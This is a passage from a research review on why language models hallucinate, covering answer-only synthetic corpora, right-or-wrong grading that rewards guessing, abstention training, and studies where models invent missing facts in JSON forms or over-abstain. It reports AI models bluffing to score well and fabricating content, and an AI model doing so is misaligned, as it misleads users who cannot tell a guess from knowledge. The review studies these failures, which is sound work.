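Generating questions from documents removes most of the remaining abstentions. A typical pipeline has a model write questions that a given document answers. FineInstructions starts with real users' requests, but it keeps a request only if a page matches it and a judge model approves the answer. Both procedures are reasonable ways to produce accurate text, but they also make a question's inclusion in the corpus depend on whether it has an answer.

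Suppose a developer collects 1,000 hypothetical requests, 700 of which can be answered from the available documents. The pipeline finds good answers to 600 of these and drops the other 100. Of the 300 unanswerable requests, it discards 290 and pairs 10 with poor answers. The corpus now contains 610 pairs, over 98% of them accurate. Although 30% of the original requests were unanswerable from the documents, no request in the corpus is paired with the reply "I don't know". A stricter filter would remove the 10 bad pairs but would not add any abstentions.

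This is a selection effect. The model sees only the requests that survived the filter, so it can learn that a request of this kind always gets an answer. Users' requests are not filtered this way. For example, a template that asks for someone's birthday appears in the training data only with the names of people whose pages give a birthday.

The format of the generated pairs may strengthen the habit of answering without knowing. When a prompt has the same headings or chat template as those pairs, hesitant replies in forum threads have little influence on the trained model's answer, however many the corpus contains.

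The effect is not quite complete. A page may state that something is unknown, as the US government page on vaccines did, and a pipeline can turn that statement into a question with an honest answer. But such an answer reports a gap in human knowledge, which the model can learn like any other fact. Developers can also add queries that call for a hedge or a refusal, as SYNTH's developers did. The next section examines the measured effects of such examples.

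The accuracy checks on Cheng and colleagues' corpora showed that most of the pairs were accurate. Grounding an answer in a document makes the training text more truthful and should reduce errors about the facts it covers. But the theorem predicts errors even when every answer in the training data is true. True answers to some questions do not show a model when to leave other questions unanswered.

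### Uncertainty that stays in the probabilities

Next-token training penalises overconfidence rather than rewarding bluffing, so it pushes a model that lacks information to spread its probability widely. If a model has no information about a birthday, giving each of 365 dates an equal probability produces a loss of 5.90. Giving one date a probability of 50% and dividing the rest equally among the others raises the average loss to 6.57, because the favoured date is usually wrong.

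A well-fitted model's uncertainty is reflected in the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, which users rarely see. The program picks one of the 365 dates and prints it just as it would print a date with a probability of 99%. The sentence reads like a confident claim because the people who wrote similar sentences knew the dates.

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal some of the variation in its answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although he was born in autumn. Someone who saw only one of these replies would have had no reason to doubt it.

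Later training could in principle teach a model to say it is unsure whenever its probabilities are spread widely. Whether training does this depends on what developers reward.

### How right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Many tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. At least one answer must have some chance of being right, so giving it scores higher on average than abstaining.

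The remedy they suggest is to subtract points for errors and to say so in the question. An answer should pay off only if its probability of being right exceeds a threshold t. If an error costs t/(1 − t) points and the answer is right with probability c, the expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above 0 exactly when c is greater than t. The table shows the expected score of two guesses under different thresholds. Abstaining scores 0 throughout.

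| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Guess with a 30% chance | Guess with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the 30% guess gains 0.3 points on average from being right and loses 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 from being wrong, for a total of −1.8. (The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version.)

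Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where a model judge grades replies on a scale, but even there admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. They argue that developers use such scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, and so end up with models that guess.

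The same pressure can affect the choice of a pretraining corpus. Cheng and colleagues compared their corpora on nine tests with fixed answer options, where a model has no way to abstain. A corpus that taught a model to recognise gaps in its information would not raise the model's scores on those tests, and might lower them if the model became more hesitant.

### A safeguard that lowers accuracy

Kalai and colleagues tested whether grading could discourage a useful safeguard by trying a simple one on four commercial models. They used the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The program kept the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise.

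The published scores, with and without a 1-point penalty for errors, allow a rough estimate of how often each model was right, wrong or silent. Each cell gives the percentage without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 61 | 28 / 9 | 1 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 42 | 44 / 14 | 7 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 36 | 47 / 15 | 4 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 34 | 30 / 20 | 33 / 46 |

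The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some correct ones. With it, every model scored lower on accuracy alone but higher when each error carried a penalty of 1.

Stating the scoring rule in the question also changed the replies. When the question mentioned credit for abstaining equivalent to a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score without the safeguard rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Evidently the models could hold back some of their weaker guesses when told the scoring rule. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than a program that always abstained would have done.

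The experiment shows that a score can penalise a safeguard, but it does not establish the historical claim that developers have rejected one for that reason. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, and that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining ignores hedges such as "I would guess".

### Whether false answers are inevitable

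*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) claims that hallucination is mathematically inevitable for any model. Its main proof lists all possible models and inputs, pairs each model with an input, and defines the "true" answer to that input as something other than the model's output. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input. Another proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can answer for every program.

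These proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly. Under their definition, any output that differs from the true answer is a hallucination, and in the halting proof the model must output yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues mention that a model could refuse, but treat this as a sign of incompleteness. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response, and so conclude that hallucinations are avoidable. Their example is a system that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, declines everything else, and never hallucinates. OpenAI's web page about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, makes the same point, "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

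The dispute is largely about definitions, and Kalai and colleagues use the more helpful one here. A user who reads "I don't know" can check another source, but a user who reads an invented date has no warning that it is wrong. Mohsin and colleagues agree with Kalai and colleagues in blaming benchmarks that mark uncertainty as wrong.

### Objections to the account

*Paper close reading* raises doubts about both halves of Kalai and colleagues' argument, although its author stresses that these are first impressions and that the rest of their paper may answer them. One doubt is whether purely random facts are the main cause of hallucinations. Many people also use the word for reasoning mistakes, such as a wrong sign in the last line of a solution to an equation, which the singleton bound does not cover. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, likewise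 ask whether a model that hallucinates lacks the relevant knowledge or has it and draws the wrong inference. Admitting ignorance would be the right reply only in the first case.

The post also suggests that graders could be at fault. Human raters and reward models can't check every fact during post-training, so they may reinforce a plausible false answer by approving it. This problem differs from right-or-wrong grading, because a penalty for errors has no effect when the grader misses the error. Kalai and colleagues note that model graders may sometimes mark a bluff as correct, but their formal analysis assumes that the grader knows which answers are right. The objection is reasonable, and it also matters for instruction-rich corpora, since a judge model often decides which generated answers to keep.

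The hardest objection, raised in the post, is that the leading commercial models hallucinate less as their scores rise, which is not what we would expect if developers train them to score well on tests that reward guessing. The *Nature* version accepts that hallucination rates have fallen substantially and that many techniques reduce them, and claims only that accuracy scores make those techniques less attractive. This is more cautious than the preprint's statement that changing the scoring is the only remedy, and it fits the evidence better. GPT-5-mini, for example, abstains often and makes far fewer errors on SimpleQA than OpenAI's earlier o4-mini, even though o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy. OpenAI evidently released a model that guesses less despite its lower accuracy score.

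The post's author repeated the birthday question on newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 answered that they didn't know. The default model on DeepSeek's website invented a date three times in a row, but answered that it didn't know when the author explicitly gave it that option. A few trials with one question prove little about any of these models, but they suggest that the DeepSeek model could recognise that it lacked the information and that its usual response to a question was to answer anyway.

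## Training data that always answers, admits ignorance or repeats a template

If a model learns from its corpus how often to decline a question, changing the replies in the corpus should change how it answers. Two pretraining projects offer evidence on this. SYNTH, the corpus generated from Wikipedia articles, deliberately includes replies that decline, correct or hedge. Yandex rewrote answers written by search models after finding that those answers had given its own model some odd habits. Neither project varied only the share of such replies. Some fine-tuning studies changed replies in a controlled way, but in models that had already finished pretraining.

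### Non-answers in SYNTH

In the part of SYNTH that teaches facts, 80% of the queries call for an ordinary answer. The rest are "negative" (10%), absurd (5%) or ambiguous (5%), and their target replies are refusals, corrections or hedges. The SYNTH team argues in *It's All Training* that without these queries a model would learn to always answer, because "every training query has a confident grounded target".

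However, the team generated these queries from articles in the corpus, like all the others. A model could learn to notice an odd question, such as one with a false premise, and still answer every normal one confidently. "When was this person born?" is a normal question, even if the corpus never mentions the person. The non-answers help with such questions only if the model generalizes from faulty questions to sound ones it can't answer.

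### Accuracy on subjects in the corpus

The SYNTH team asked models "What do you know about" each of 500 subjects from the corpus's Wikipedia articles. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split the replies into single claims and checked whether the article supported each claim, contradicted it or left it open. The team then calculated

precision = supported claims / (supported claims + contradicted claims).

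The last column of the table gives the share of all claims that the article supported, averaged over the subjects. The first model in each group was trained on SYNTH.

| Model | Training tokens | Precision | Supported share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **About 300 million parameters** | | | |
| Baguettotron-350M | 200 billion | 65.1% | 32.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 4 trillion | 61.8% | 26.6% |
| LFM2.5-350M | 28 trillion | 59.3% | 22.0% |
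| Gemma-3-270M | 2 trillion | 57.6% | 19.4% |
| OPT-350M | 180 billion | 17.2% | 6.6% |
| **600 million or more** | | | |
| Baguettotron-600M | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 5 trillion | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| **Models that use some of their parameters per token** | | | |
| Baguettotron-MoE | 50 billion | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 5.1 trillion | 82.6% | 33.4% |
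| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 2 trillion | 82.9% | 38.3% |

The SYNTH models had the highest supported share in every group. They also had the highest precision in the first two groups, though Baguettotron-600M's lead over Phi-4-mini is within the margins of error. Monad, a SYNTH model with 56 million parameters, had a precision of 42.9%, so more of its checkable claims were false than true.

The SYNTH team attributes part of the precision gap to models declining to invent facts. These scores are weak evidence for that. Neither score measures whether a model declined, and every subject came from SYNTH's source articles, so the SYNTH models should know the subjects unusually well whether or not they have learned to decline.

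### Subjects missing from the corpus

A second test gives better evidence. The team chose 600 other Wikipedia articles from outside SYNTH's sources and matched them to the first group by page views and by the share about people. The team then compared Baguettotron-MoE with OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token. A judge model classified each reply as an abstention or an attempted answer.

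| Subjects | SYNTH model abstained | Its precision when it answered | OLMoE abstained | Its precision when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source articles | 19.8% | 81.8% | 0.8% | 82.7% |
| Other articles | 66.8% | 61.7% | 7.2% | 81.1% |
| Other articles whose titles never occur in SYNTH | 74.2% | 55.2% | 11.9% | 77.5% |

The SYNTH model abstained more than three times as often on subjects outside its source articles as on subjects in them, even though the question had the same wording for every subject and contained nothing absurd. A model that had only learned to decline a fifth of all questions would have abstained equally often in both groups. The difference is fairly strong evidence that the model responds to its own lack of knowledge, or at least to how unfamiliar a name is.

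The model still gave answers about a third of the unfamiliar subjects, and 38% of the checkable claims in those answers were false. It also declined to describe a fifth of the subjects in its source articles, a substantial loss if it could have described them. Some of these refusals may have been justified, because the model trained on less than one full pass through the corpus.

OLMoE's precision barely fell, and web text covers many of these subjects, so its low abstention rate doesn't mean that it guessed recklessly. In attempted answers about the 600 outside subjects, OLMoE made 10,581 supported claims and 2,459 contradicted ones, while the SYNTH model made 960 and 596. The SYNTH model would have given a user far fewer false claims, but also far less correct information.

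The comparison can't show whether the non-answers caused the abstention, because SYNTH also has reasoning traces that mark uncertain claims, and it repeats some facts many times while omitting others. The team trained one model without the traces but none without the non-answers. A direct test would train otherwise identical models with, for example, 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% non-answers and ask them about familiar and unfamiliar subjects. None of the pretraining experiments described so far isolates the effect of the share of non-answers.

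### Symbols for uncertainty

The SYNTH team also tested whether the certainty symbols in a model's reasoning trace predict the quality of its answer. They counted the high-confidence and low-confidence symbols in each trace, labelled the trace by the more common kind, and dropped ties. The table shows the average share of claims that the source article supported.

| Model | Mostly confident symbols | Mostly uncertain symbols |
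|---|---|---|
| Monad (56 million parameters) | 17% | 17% |
| Baguettotron-350M | 35% | 25% |
| Baguettotron-600M | 44% | 40% |
| Baguettotron-MoE | 50% | 41% |

In the three larger models, answers after uncertain traces were less accurate and contained about 15–20% fewer claims, so the symbols carry some information. Users still can't rely on them to decide which answers to trust, because the difference in accuracy was only 4 points for Baguettotron-600M, and no model had more than half of its claims supported even after confident traces. Monad made slightly fewer claims after uncertain traces (10.6 instead of 11.7), but its accuracy did not change.

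### Ambiguous questions and fixed templates

Yandex added users' search queries to its pretraining data, along with answers from specialised search models that draw on retrieved documents and cite their sources. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes two recurring problems with these answers. Some picked one reading of an ambiguous question without saying so, and some kept repeating the same template.

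One training query was a Russian question about crows laying eggs that could be about the number of eggs, the incubation time or the breeding season. The training answer said that a hooded crow lays four to six eggs between late March and May. Yandex then gave the model a similar question, meant to be about incubation time. With no sample questions in the prompt, the model answered that a crow lays four to six eggs. When the prompt began with a sample question and answer about the year of Pushkin's birth, the model gave the breeding season. With two samples, it correctly gave the incubation time, 18–19 days.

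The repeated template came from questions about people's ages. Training answers gave a living person's age with a birth date, and a dead person's age with birth and death dates. After this training, the model gave the poet Lermontov's age as 26 and added the unrequested dates "1814–1841". The extra dates are harmless in that answer, but they became a problem when the prompt included a sample that mentioned dates.

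| Sample in the prompt | Answer for Lermontov's age | Answer for the living writer Pelevin's age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 years (1814–1841) | 63 years (born in 1962) |
| Pushkin's birth year | 1814 | 63 years |
| Pushkin's years of birth and death | 1814–1841 | 63 years |
| Samples without dates | 26 years | 63 years |

The model was evidently able to give Lermontov's age, but a single sample could make it give a date instead. A fixed template can therefore affect the content of a model's answer as well as its presentation. Researchers who always use the same samples in a benchmark could miss this fault or mistake it for missing knowledge.

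Yandex responded by rewriting the question-answer data in different styles and contexts. After training on the rewritten data, the model no longer made these mistakes on the examples tested. But Yandex reports only individual replies, not error rates over a large set of questions, so we don't know how common the mistakes were or how completely the rewrites removed them. Generating the rewrites also takes compute.

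Varied wording doesn't by itself teach a model to decline to answer. If every rewrite of the crow question comes with a definite answer, the training data contains no example of someone asking what the question means. Yandex's experiment concerns how a model chooses between several answers, so it provides little evidence about how a model responds when it has no answer.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

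Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned many facts, so researchers can check which answers in the tuning data are new to it. They can't do this at the start of pretraining, when every fact is new. The results below therefore don't predict how the same data would affect a model if it were part of a pretraining corpus.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) used Google's PaLM 2-S base model and factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?". Before tuning, the researchers asked each question with ten different sets of sample questions. Each time, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, and they called a fact unknown if none of these answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets of questions and correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts.

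The table shows accuracy for sets that contain only one kind of fact. Accuracy was measured at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and again after 50 passes.

| The model's answers before tuning | Accuracy on all test questions | Accuracy on test questions it had always answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always correct | 40.5 / 40.0 | 98.7 / 98.4 |
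| Most likely answer sometimes correct | 43.6 / 43.2 | 98.4 / 97.5 |
| Correct only in random samples | 39.2 / 35.4 | 95.0 / 73.5 |
| Never correct | 37.5 / 25.8 | 95.6 / 55.8 |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers to almost half of the test questions that it had reliably answered before. The damage came mainly late in training because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect as

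accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, as shares of the whole tuning set. With half the examples of each kind, learning all the known ones and none of the unknown ones gives a predicted accuracy of about 40.6%. Learning the unknown ones as well lowers it to 36.4%. For seven kinds of relation left out of the tuning data, both effects had the same direction but were less than half as large.

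Stopping training early avoids most of the harm. Removing the unknown examples also works and didn't reduce accuracy in these experiments, but the model then can't learn the removed facts. Tuning on facts the model sometimes got right gave the highest overall accuracy, so keeping only the facts it knows best isn't ideal.

### Forgetting or a habit of answering

These results could mean that tuning on unfamiliar answers teaches a model to answer regardless of what it knows. But the test questions covered facts the model knew before tuning, so it could instead have forgotten them. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026).

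In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was tuned on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts first rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown ones. Accuracy remained stable when the tuning data contained only known facts, so training on answers to questions was not enough by itself to cause the decline.

In another experiment, the researchers invented the new facts. Some were about things with natural-sounding names, such as a city called Bergadena, and others were about random strings of characters. Facts about named things caused more forgetting as their number grew, while facts about random strings caused almost none, even when there were a million of them. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. A general habit of answering should have caused similar forgetting with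 both kinds of fact, so the new facts seem to have interfered with old ones that the network represents in a similar way.

This is good evidence about why models lose known facts. A corpus of answers could still teach a model to answer when it shouldn't, because Kaplan and colleagues count a reply as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before tuning, so their test would exclude questions about people the model has never encountered.

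They also tested two remedies. Training only the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, left accuracy on the other known facts at 93.1%, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts. Penalising changes to the model's output probabilities reduced the drop in accuracy on known facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. On ordinary instruction data from Alpaca, the attention-only model's replies won 47.2% of comparisons, those from standard tuning won 50.5%, and those from the penalty method won 52.3%.

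### Borrowed phrases and longer answers

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) reports mistakes much like the one about crows. When asked what causes the northern lights, a tuned Llama-2-7B model described places to see them, which was the answer to another question in its tuning data. A tuned model asked about the largest and shortest words in English borrowed from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

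Human experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the models' replies and looked for related examples in the tuning data. They found such examples for 87% of 1,000 marked phrases when tuning had changed all the model's parameters, and for 13.9% of 500 phrases when it used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. These figures depend on the experts' judgement of what is related, because the researchers did not remove the suspected examples and tune the model again.

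Ghosh and colleagues tested the effect of answer length directly. LIMA's responses are long and detailed, and a model tuned on them sometimes began with correct facts and then invented more to fill out the reply. They had GPT-4 shorten the responses and tuned the model again. GPT-4 rated the new replies as more factual and more helpful, but they had less depth, so users lost correct detail on questions the model could have answered at length.

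### Teaching a model to say it is unsure

A more direct remedy is to train the model to express doubt about questions it gets wrong. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first had a base model answer every training question. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. A forum reply that says "I don't know" reflects its writer's knowledge, which may not match the model's.

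The R-Tuning paper also tested questions that have no proper answer because they contradict common sense or mention invented concepts. The table gives refusal rates for the base model, after ordinary tuning, and after R-Tuning. The prompts for the first two versions included permission to refuse.

| Model | FalseQA | NEC | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 10% / 2% / 87% | 7% / 1% / 96% | 19% / 5% / 91% |
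| LLaMA-7B | 9% / 18% / 97% | 2% / 21% / 99% | 17% / 35% / 95% |
| LLaMA-13B | 24% / 6% / 96% | 5% / 2% / 98% | 28% / 12% / 97% |

The ordinary tuning data included an answer to every question. Tuning on this data made two of the models refuse less often but made LLaMA-7B refuse more often. The direct evidence that such data teaches models a habit of answering is therefore mixed, at least for brief fine-tuning.

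R-Tuning's refusal rates are very high, but a model that was unsure about everything would reach 100%. Accuracy was calculated only on questions the model chose to answer, so unnecessary refusals did not lower it. A second measure, which is higher when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, gave mixed results outside the training subjects. With R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B scored 77.4 on unfamiliar MMLU subjects, compared with 67.4 after ordinary tuning, but LLaMA-7B scored 74.6 on unfamiliar ParaRel questions, compared with 78.1 after ordinary tuning.

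Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal is a general skill that transfers to new tasks, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites later findings that abstention learned in instruction tuning transfers poorly across subjects and models, and that fine-tuning can weaken it.

Some tuning sets avoid the need to measure what a model knows. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses clearly worded questions that lack the information needed for an answer, with replies written by DeepSeek-V3 that abstain and then ask for what is missing. These replies suit any model because the question itself is incomplete. Training on them does not teach a model when to decline a complete question about an unfamiliar person.

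### Rewards for "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used reinforcement learning to adjust how often a model abstains. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know". If an answer has a probability c of being right, its expected reward is 2c − 1, so answering pays only when

c > (1 + r)/2.

Two models were tuned on medical exam questions, each with four possible answers and an added "I don't know" option. Each table cell gives the percentages of correct, wrong and abstaining replies.

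| Reward for abstaining | Probability needed to answer | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, a random guess among four options did as well on average as abstaining, and neither model abstained. At 0.3, the weaker Granite model stopped answering. Qwen's wrong and correct answers each fell by 17 percentage points compared with before training, so its score hardly changed if an error loses one point and abstaining earns nothing. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

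Before reinforcement learning, Granite almost never said "I don't know" on open-ended maths problems. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce replies that a model sometimes produces, and it raised the share of correct answers to 66% without producing any abstentions. Jha and colleagues therefore used supervised tuning first, replacing the answers to a random 30% of the questions in the medical set with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of maths problems.

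Random labels teach a model to abstain more often without showing it when to do so, much like the corpus abstentions in the previous section. The researchers count the result as a success because wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, while correct ones fell only from 46% to 35%. But compared with reinforcement learning alone, the extra step cut wrong answers by 8 percentage points and correct ones by 31, though the two runs also used slightly different rewards. Labelling only the questions the model had got wrong did even worse on maths, with 21% correct, 34% wrong and 44% abstentions. The researchers attribute this to the high share of "I don't know" replies after that supervised step, about 60%, and suggest trying 20–30%.

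## How finished models behave when they lack the answer

In the fine-tuning studies, researchers changed a model's training data and then checked its replies. They can also ask unmodified released models for facts that don't exist or that nobody supplied. These tests cover models that people use. They also include one family, Pythia, whose developers did not add synthetic instructions to its corpus.

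### Works by an invented artist

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what a model writes once it runs out of knowledge. They replaced the subjects of questions that call for a list with made-up names. One prompt was "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura", followed by the start of a numbered list. No such artist exists, so every item a model adds is false. The researchers counted an item as a hallucination the first time it appeared and as a repetition after that.

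None of the Pythia models declined to continue. About 15% of answers from models with fewer than 1 billion parameters were newly invented titles, compared with over 30% from larger models, which repeated themselves less. The larger models' false titles were more varied, which makes them harder to spot than the same title 20 times in a row. The higher percentage doesn't show that larger models fabricate more often, because repeated titles are also false.

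Longer training had a similar effect on questions with real answers, such as what colours the Olympic rings are. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself. Later checkpoints gave more correct items and more invented ones.

The prompts asked for 25 items even when far fewer correct items existed, which pushes a model to invent some. But when the researchers left out the number, hallucinated items still rose from 2.9 to 6.2 per list as the Pythia models grew, while repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7. After seeing three short example lists that each ended when the correct items ran out, Pythia stopped early slightly more often but still averaged more than seven false items.

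Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, had no added model-written instructions and answers, so models don't need such data to complete text confidently when they lack the answer. Ordinary text seems to be enough, since lists of an artist's works, like sentences about birthdays, rarely end with an admission of ignorance. The test can't show whether an instruction-rich corpus strengthens the habit, because the Pythia models never declined. It also uses lists, and the models might respond differently to a direct question about Tanemura.

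### Forms with required fields

Software often asks a model to reply in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields with values. In *PhantomFill* (2026), the independent researcher Rana Muhammad Usman tested whether a required field leads a model to invent a missing fact. He wrote 40 social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the text of any reply. He then asked each model how people had reacted, using three formats:

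- a few sentences of free text
- a JSON form in which every field accepts "insufficient evidence" or an empty value
- a JSON form that requires a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction, with no option for missing evidence

Any description of the replies had to be an invention. The table shows how often each model supplied one.

| Model | Free text | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
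|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The jump from 2% to 100% is for GPT-5.5 alone, which invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials in free text and in all 40 with required fields. Most of the open models already invented a reaction in free text, so the form could raise their rates only slightly. Haiku and Opus had low rates with required fields because they usually refused to fill in the form. Haiku wrote an explanation instead in all 40 trials, and Opus refused in 39 of 53.

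A model can answer the required form honestly only by breaking the format, so GPT-5.5's 100% shows that it followed the format at the expense of honesty. The form that lets a model report missing evidence is a fairer test. GPT-5.5 reported it every time, while the open models usually did not.

Usman also ran five open models with software that blocks any token that would make the JSON invalid. Every field still allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value. In about 200 trials, no model used either option for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction, though 12 replies did for how controversial the post was. Usman takes this as a sign that the models refuse to abstain. A simpler explanation is that they have learned what such fields normally contain.

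A second set of inputs was 20 customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing in free text, but it invented at least one field in every required form. It made up the customer's mood in all 20 forms and complaints in 3, but it never invented a quotation, writing "no quote available" instead. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that the model "quotes customers it never heard". Most of the inventions were in fields restricted to a fixed list, which left the model no way to express doubt.

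Sonnet invented something for 90% of the posts, but neither it nor any other Claude model invented anything about the tickets. A model's behaviour in one setting is evidently a poor guide to its behaviour in another. The study is small, and a judge model scored the free text while a program scored the forms. A second judge agreed with the first 93% of the time, so judging errors are unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's jump.

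*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that models whose output followed the required structure more than 97% of the time still got 17% to 31% of the values wrong, even though the answers were available.

### An extra option that increases abstention

The answer format can also make a model decline to answer too often. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) logic puzzles whose conclusions were either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, which was never correct, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

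A random word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect as "Unknown". In one reply, the model wrote that it would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions made little difference.

Ling and colleagues argue that the models were imitating abstention on puzzles they could solve, because they got about 66% of these puzzles right when they could no longer choose to abstain. But guessing between true and false would get 50% right on average, so a model could reach 66% by knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. Many of the abstentions may therefore have been reasonable.

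The researchers report that this habit emerges through instruction tuning. If so, tuning can teach a model to abstain because of the options it is given, as well as because of gaps in its knowledge.

### Components that favour answering

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten instruction-tuned models for the components that affect whether a model answers or abstains. They tested two models each from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral, Phi-4 and Gemma families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the questions had no definite answer, and others came with passages that lacked the necessary information. Just before a model wrote its first token, the researchers calculated

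margin = score of the likeliest token that starts an answer − score of the likeliest token that starts an abstention.

A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and this prediction matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. Margins tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information that an answer was missing. But the margin was still positive for between 11% (Qwen 3.5 9B) and 41% (Gemma 3 4B) of these questions, depending on the model.

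The margin is a sum of contributions from the network's attention heads and its MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. Nguyen and colleagues gave every component a gate that could reduce its output, and trained the gates to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. They then continued training twice, once with pressure to open all the gates and once to close them. They identified the components that mattered by finding the gates that did not move under this pressure. These components made up 5.2% of the total in the median model. Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining.

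To test the components' effects, the researchers multiplied their outputs by up to three. The table gives averages over the ten models.

| Change to the model | Answered an unanswerable question | Abstained on an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Stronger abstention components | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Stronger answering components | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Strengthening the abstention components reduced by about a third the answers models gave when they should have abstained, with a decrease in all ten models. But needless abstentions rose by almost as many percentage points. The models became more reluctant to answer in general and little better at distinguishing questions they should answer from those they shouldn't.

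The labels for the components are somewhat too simple. Removing the "answering" components turned 31.7% of abstentions into answers but only 3.4% of answers into abstentions. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

A small separate network, given the components' contributions as input, was better than the models at deciding when to answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half the questions were answerable, as the published figures imply, answers given when abstaining was correct fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering more of the answerable questions.

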